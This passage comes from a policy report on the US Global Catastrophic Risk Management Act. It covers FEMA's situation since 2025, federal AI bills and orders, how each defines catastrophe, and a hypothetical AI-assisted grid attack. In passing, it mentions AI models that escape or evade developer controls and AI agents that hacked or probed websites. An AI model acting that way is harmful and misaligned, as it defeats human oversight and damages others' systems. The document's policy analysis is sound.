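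The annex is harder to enforce because section 7305 sets no deadline for it. Congress could amend the section to add one, perhaps in another annual defense law, or give DHS money for the annex on the condition that it finish by a set date. An outside group could try to sue over the delay, but it would first have to show that the missing plan had harmed it, which would be difficult.

### FEMA since 2025

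FEMA would have struggled to take on a large new plan during this period, even if it had been willing. It had no permanent head for more than a year and a half after President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump named Hamilton temporary head that month and, within days, suggested getting rid of the agency. Hamilton later told a House hearing that eliminating FEMA would not be in the public's interest, and lost the job the next day, according to the Associated Press' *Trump's pick to lead the nation's embattled disaster relief agency faces questions* (2026). By the time Trump nominated Hamilton to return in 2026, the administration was backing away from its promises to dismantle the agency.

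The Senate confirmed Hamilton to lead FEMA in early August (Aoun Angueira, 2026, *Senate confirms Hamilton to lead FEMA and clears more than 70 other*). Hamilton arrived on 10 August (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). An acting head could have led the exercise that the Act requires, but would have been less able to commit the agency to a plan that takes years.

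How staffing has changed is less clear. The part of FEMA that runs national exercises had nearly 3,000 people in fiscal year 2024, according to FEMA, but most of its offices deal with other matters, such as flood insurance and grants. It also sent more than 1,300 people to help with disasters that year, including Hurricanes Helene and Milton, so long-term planning competes with emergencies for staff even in a well-staffed year. No reliable figure for its size since then has turned up. In July 2026, according to Ludwig, House Democrats claimed that the administration had left the country unprepared by moving relief workers to immigration enforcement. This accusation from the opposing party does not show whether anyone working on the annex was moved.

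Two separate efforts to reform FEMA could also change who is responsible for the annex. In January 2025 Trump created the FEMA Review Council, which the Secretaries of Homeland Security and Defense co-chair. Its report was due that October. The council postponed a vote planned for December, and Trump then extended its term, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). The council approved its recommendations on 7 May 2026. It wants the government to phase them in over two to three years, but the Congressional Research Service notes that many would probably need new laws.

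The other effort is the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans (FEMA) Act of 2025, a House bill that would take FEMA out of DHS and make it an independent, cabinet-level agency. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved it 57 to 3 in September 2025. By the end of June 2026 it had 87 cosponsors from both parties but no companion bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The full House had not voted on it by 16 July, when Davidson (2026) reported a new push by its sponsors in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

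The bill would complicate the 2022 Act unless Congress also reassigned the Act's duties. The Secretary of Homeland Security would still have to write the annex, while an independent FEMA would have to test it. The bill would also give FEMA its own inspector general, separate from that of DHS. But the committee that approved the bill, which is one of the four that receive the statutory report, could also use it to solve the problem by adding a section that gives FEMA the whole planning job and a deadline.

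The agencies that DHS must work with on the annex have changed too. They include the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID), represented by its Administrator, which ran American disaster relief abroad until the State Department took over its remaining aid programs in July 2025. The State Department is also on the list, so DHS can still consult it about relief from allied countries, but USAID's experience of feeding people where governments had collapsed would have been useful for the annex.

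### Moving preparedness toward the states

On 18 March 2025 Trump signed an order to give states, local governments and individuals a larger role in preparing for disasters. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) called for a National Resilience Strategy within 90 days (by 16 June 2025) and a National Risk Register within 240 days (by 13 November 2025).

The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) came out in June, about a year late. It does not mention the Act, but it overlaps with the annex in several places, including the annex's provisions on personal readiness. The strategy calls for households to keep basic supplies, states to build reliable stockpiles, and the government to test its plans for catastrophic incidents under simulated disrupted conditions.

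They differ on what happens when state governments fail. The strategy makes the federal government responsible for "decisive reinforcement" when a disruption exceeds what states and communities can handle. That could cover the blackout, but the strategy does not explain how federal agencies would feed people if state governments had stopped working. The strategy is a short statement of principles and could not serve as the annex.

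The White House also wants officials to base their risk estimates on realistic assessments and not on "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". An official could use that line to dismiss the annex's assumptions, which are certainly extreme, but Congress has told DHS which conditions to assume, and a White House strategy cannot override a law. A long blackout is also not fantastical, since the White House warns in the same strategy about space weather, which can damage power grids.

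The risk register would overlap more with the statutory report than with the annex. Under the White House order, it must identify and quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure and the people who use it. That is a narrower scope than the statutory report's, which must cover threats to civilization as a whole. Read literally, the order also leaves out accidents, such as an AI system that fails without anyone intending harm, while the Act covers accidental threats from new technologies. But the government must review the register at least every four years, rather than every ten as with the statutory report, and must use its numbers when setting budget priorities. A good register could therefore do more than the Act to keep officials' attention on some of these risks.

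It is unclear whether the register exists. In June 2026, seven months after it was due, the White House still wrote of its "implementation" as being in the future. That could mean officials had not finished it, or had finished it but not yet put it to use.

The same order could also disrupt the plans that DHS must attach the annex to. It directed the national security adviser to review Presidential Policy Directive 8, the 2011 directive behind the federal system of preparedness plans, and to recommend changes or a replacement. It also directed the Secretary of Homeland Security to propose changes to the categories that FEMA uses to organize disaster response, which appear throughout the 2023 plan. The Act makes no exception for a reorganization, and the order requires agencies to follow existing law when carrying it out, although DHS might reasonably prefer to wait for the new system before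 writing a long annex to the old one. If the President abolished the operational plans, Congress would probably have to amend section 7305 to specify where the strategy belongs.

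## The Act beside US AI policy and new planning proposals

The Act covers AI only as one of the "emerging technologies" in the U.S. Code's list of threats. DHS and FEMA must assess such threats and plan for the civilians they might harm, but the Act places no duty on the companies that build AI. Since 2023, presidents and members of Congress have dealt with those companies through separate orders, agreements and bills, many of which rely on the Department of Commerce. FEMA has had little visible role in any of them.

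### Federal AI policy since 2023

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, ten months after the Act. It required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, according to CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster. The order also gave DHS work that overlapped with the Act. The Secretary had to set up a board of advisers on AI in critical infrastructure, and to evaluate how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DHS published that evaluation in 2024, the same year as the RAND assessment. The evaluation would have been useful for the statutory report, but it is unclear whether DHS used it for that purpose.

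Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Only Congress can repeal the Act, but the Act has no rule on test results to replace the one Trump removed.

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about speeding up AI development, but it also recommended that Commerce evaluate advanced models for national security risks and that federal cybersecurity officials add AI to their incident response playbooks. Those playbooks deal with computer systems, so they would not help FEMA supply food in a catastrophe.

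In June 2026 Trump signed an order under which companies can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI safety advocacy group, told the news outlet NOTUS that this was "an immense shift" in tone from a White House that had rejected AI safety as a concern. The order also requires CISA, the DHS cybersecurity agency, to work with the Treasury, the National Security Agency and industry to find and fix software flaws, CGTN reports. Fixing these flaws could prevent some of the blackouts that FEMA would otherwise have to manage, but it is separate from planning for blackouts.

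Congress has considered stricter rules. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to yearly audits, and the largest would also need continuing checks by licensed outside organizations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

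Rozen (2026) reported on 11 September, in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, that Senate negotiators had discussed a "duty of care" requiring AI companies to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". Under one version, the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Trump suggested on 14 September that existing powers were enough, according to a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

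The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on 29 September covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) describes the accord as "morally binding", with room for legislation later.

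Anthropic, one of the six companies, had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a federal court of an imminent danger, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Critics objected that the draft's outside evaluators would need no license. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic called the part that would override state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

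It is unclear whether the executive orders, the Action Plan or the accord cite the Act. The summary of the FRONTIER Act from Rep. Trahan's office does not mention the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, DHS or FEMA. Under the FRONTIER bill, developers would report serious incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. FEMA might therefore learn of an AI emergency only if Commerce notified it.

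### What counts as a catastrophe in each

The AI bills use "catastrophic" for much smaller events than those covered by the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk. The table compares the Act's two thresholds with the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and with press reports of Anthropic's draft.

| Threshold | Minimum harm | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|
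| The Act: global catastrophic risk | Significant harm or setback to civilization at the global scale | Any |
| The Act: catastrophic incident | Extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption in an area | Any natural or man-made disaster |
| FRONTIER Act: catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | An advanced model helps with a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escapes control |
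| Anthropic's draft: grounds for blocking a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | A biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model that evades its developer's controls |

The Act does not say how many deaths make a global catastrophe. One standard that Willis and colleagues considered, the death of a quarter of humanity, is about 40 million times higher than the AI bills' threshold of 50 people. Each threshold suits its purpose, because a regulator needs to act while the harm is still small, whereas an assessment of threats to civilization made every ten years would be unmanageable if it included every attack that could injure 50 people.

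AI is not known to have caused harm that meets even the lower threshold. In the summer of 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents hacked or probed websites. None of those reported by mid-October appeared to have caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Politico, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

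However, the Act covers some disasters that the AI bills do not. The FRONTIER Act requires the harm to come from "a single incident", which would exclude the kind of slow-moving catastrophe that worried Boudreaux at RAND. The bill also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. If a military warning system using AI falsely reported incoming missiles and a president believed it, the bill would probably not cover the resulting nuclear war. The Act would cover it because its definition depends on the size of the disaster, regardless of who was using the software.

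### A hypothetical attack on a power grid

Suppose that in January 2027 criminals use an American company's most advanced AI model to find unknown flaws in the control systems of electric utilities around Chicago. They cut off power to four million people for ten days. The cold and the failure of medical equipment kill 300 people, and burst pipes and ruined transformers cost $6 billion.

If the FRONTIER Act were law, the attack would easily meet its threshold, because the model helped the criminals with a cyber weapon in a way that public sources could not have. The developer would have to report the incident to Commerce. If the Secretary of Commerce thought another attack was imminent, a provisional order could suspend the model for up to 45 days. A final order could then last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

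Under Anthropic's draft, the government would respond to the same attack more slowly. The 300 deaths would be strong evidence that the model was dangerous, but Commerce would still have to persuade a judge that further harm was foreseeable and imminent. Neither bill would restore power, and suspending the model would not stop criminals who had already found the flaws they needed.

The blackout would clearly be a catastrophic incident under the Act, but no duty in the Act begins when a disaster strikes. By then, DHS should have written the annex and FEMA should have tested it. If the annex did not exist, FEMA would use its power outage annex and ordinary disaster law. That would probably work reasonably well in this case, because the state governments would still be functioning and other states could send crews.

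DHS would have good reason to discuss the attack in its next statutory report, even though the attack would not be a global catastrophe, because the Act's definition of a threat includes the systemic failure of critical infrastructure. But that report is not due until 23 December 2033, almost seven years after the attack.

If the model had instead helped someone to release a virus that killed 50 million people around the world, the disaster would meet all four thresholds, and the annex could matter a great deal. If it had given someone secret know-how for a chemical weapon that killed 60 people, the attack would meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold but probably neither of the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act's thresholds. It would also fall outside Anthropic's draft, which covers biological weapons but not chemical ones.

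### A deadline and more frequent assessments

The simplest change would be to restore the one-year deadline for the civilian strategy, which was in Portman and Peters's bill when it went to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in June 2022. A fixed date for the annex would also make the later deadlines firm.

A deadline alone might achieve little. The statutory report had one, and there is no public record that the Secretary met it. DHS could also rush out an annex that repeated its hurricane plans, particularly if Congress provided no money. The FRONTIER Act, by comparison, combines deadlines with ways to check on the work. Commerce would have 180 days to issue each of three sets of rules, Congress would receive every emergency order, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on the outside organizations that check developers. The 2022 Act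 has no similar checks on the annex.

The ten-year gap between reports is hard to defend for AI. RAND's researchers searched the literature in September 2023, so their evidence will be ten years old when the next report is due. Roger Pielke Jr. recommended in 2024 that the government update the assessment every year or two. That would take more staff time and outside research, and much of the effort would be wasted on supervolcanoes and asteroids, whose risks barely change from year to year. The case for frequent updates is much stronger for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, where the risk is rising and new evidence arrives quickly.

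### A standing committee or a dedicated agency

The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supported the interagency body in the 2022 bill as "the first critical step towards a national preparedness plan". The federation, a research and advocacy group, argued that the United States had been slow to respond to threats ranging from pandemics to climate change. Reviving the committee that Congress dropped would fill a gap by again giving the work leaders whom Congress could hold to account.

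One objection is that a new committee would duplicate the National Security Council, which already brings departments together, and with no budget it might only add meetings. It also could not order its members to buy food or change their plans unless Congress gave it that power.

Sam Weiss Evans proposed a more ambitious change for biological threats in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026). He argued that no federal body is primarily responsible for detecting and preventing biological threats to the country, and that the government waits for something to go wrong and then gives the problem to whichever agency is most convenient. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, whose eleven members include four sitting members of Congress, unanimously called for a dedicated federal capability in 2025. The Biosecurity Modernization and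 Innovation Act of 2026 would require the White House to look for gaps in the current system and write a plan to fix them, which could lead to a new agency.

Evans's best example is gene synthesis, the manufacture of DNA from a digital sequence. Companies that sell DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, but he wrote that even basic oversight has taken two decades. He thought a single responsible agency could have introduced screening in 18 months. This is a guess, since no such agency exists, and merging many offices could easily take longer than 18 months by itself. Still, his argument is a reason not to rely on a committee alone, because Evans thinks small fixes to a scattered system create "the illusion of progress".

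A biosecurity agency could give DHS much better evidence on engineered pandemics, but it would be responsible for only one kind of threat. The Act covers a wider problem, and someone would still have to compare the risk of engineered pandemics with the risks from nuclear war and AI, and plan for disasters that involve more than one of these threats.

A new office can also be too weak for its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes that complaint about the planned AI office at Commerce. The 2022 Act is a warning because Congress gave DHS and FEMA a long list of duties without authorizing any money for them.

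### Probabilities and AI emergencies

The Act already requires an estimate of total risk, so obtaining the missing number depends more on enforcement than on a new law. The U.S. House of Representatives bill could still supply some of the evidence. It would require licensed outside organizations to judge whether a company's precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. RAND's researchers doubted that anyone could produce reliable probabilities for such new risks, and the bill would not necessarily solve that problem, because its definition does not require a numerical estimate. It would at least make experts examine the question regularly for particular models, with access to company records.

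Under this standard, a model with enormous expected benefits could pass even if its chance of causing a catastrophe were fairly high. The standard also addresses only the risk from each company's models, so DHS would still have to estimate the combined risk from many models and other threats.

The 2025 Action Plan proposed better responses to AI incidents in computer systems, and the FRONTIER Act would let Commerce suspend a dangerous model, but neither is a federal plan for helping people who lose power or water in an AI emergency. FEMA's 2023 response plan has no annex for AI, and RAND left AI out of its advice on response and recovery.

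FEMA is not an obvious choice to lead the technical work. Commerce has the government's in-house AI safety researchers, according to the Reuters story in Ya Libnan, and CISA knows more than FEMA about cyberattacks. An AI annex might also duplicate the annexes for power outages and biological incidents.

That objection is convincing for the Chicago blackout, where the attack is over and the main task is to look after people until the power returns. It is weaker if an AI system is still attacking, because repaired equipment could fail again and the software that responders use might not be safe. FEMA would then need Commerce and CISA to tell it which systems it could trust, while it handled food, water and shelter. The agencies would have to agree on that division of work in advance. An exercise under section 7306 could test it without any change to the law if DHS included such an emergency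 in the annex.
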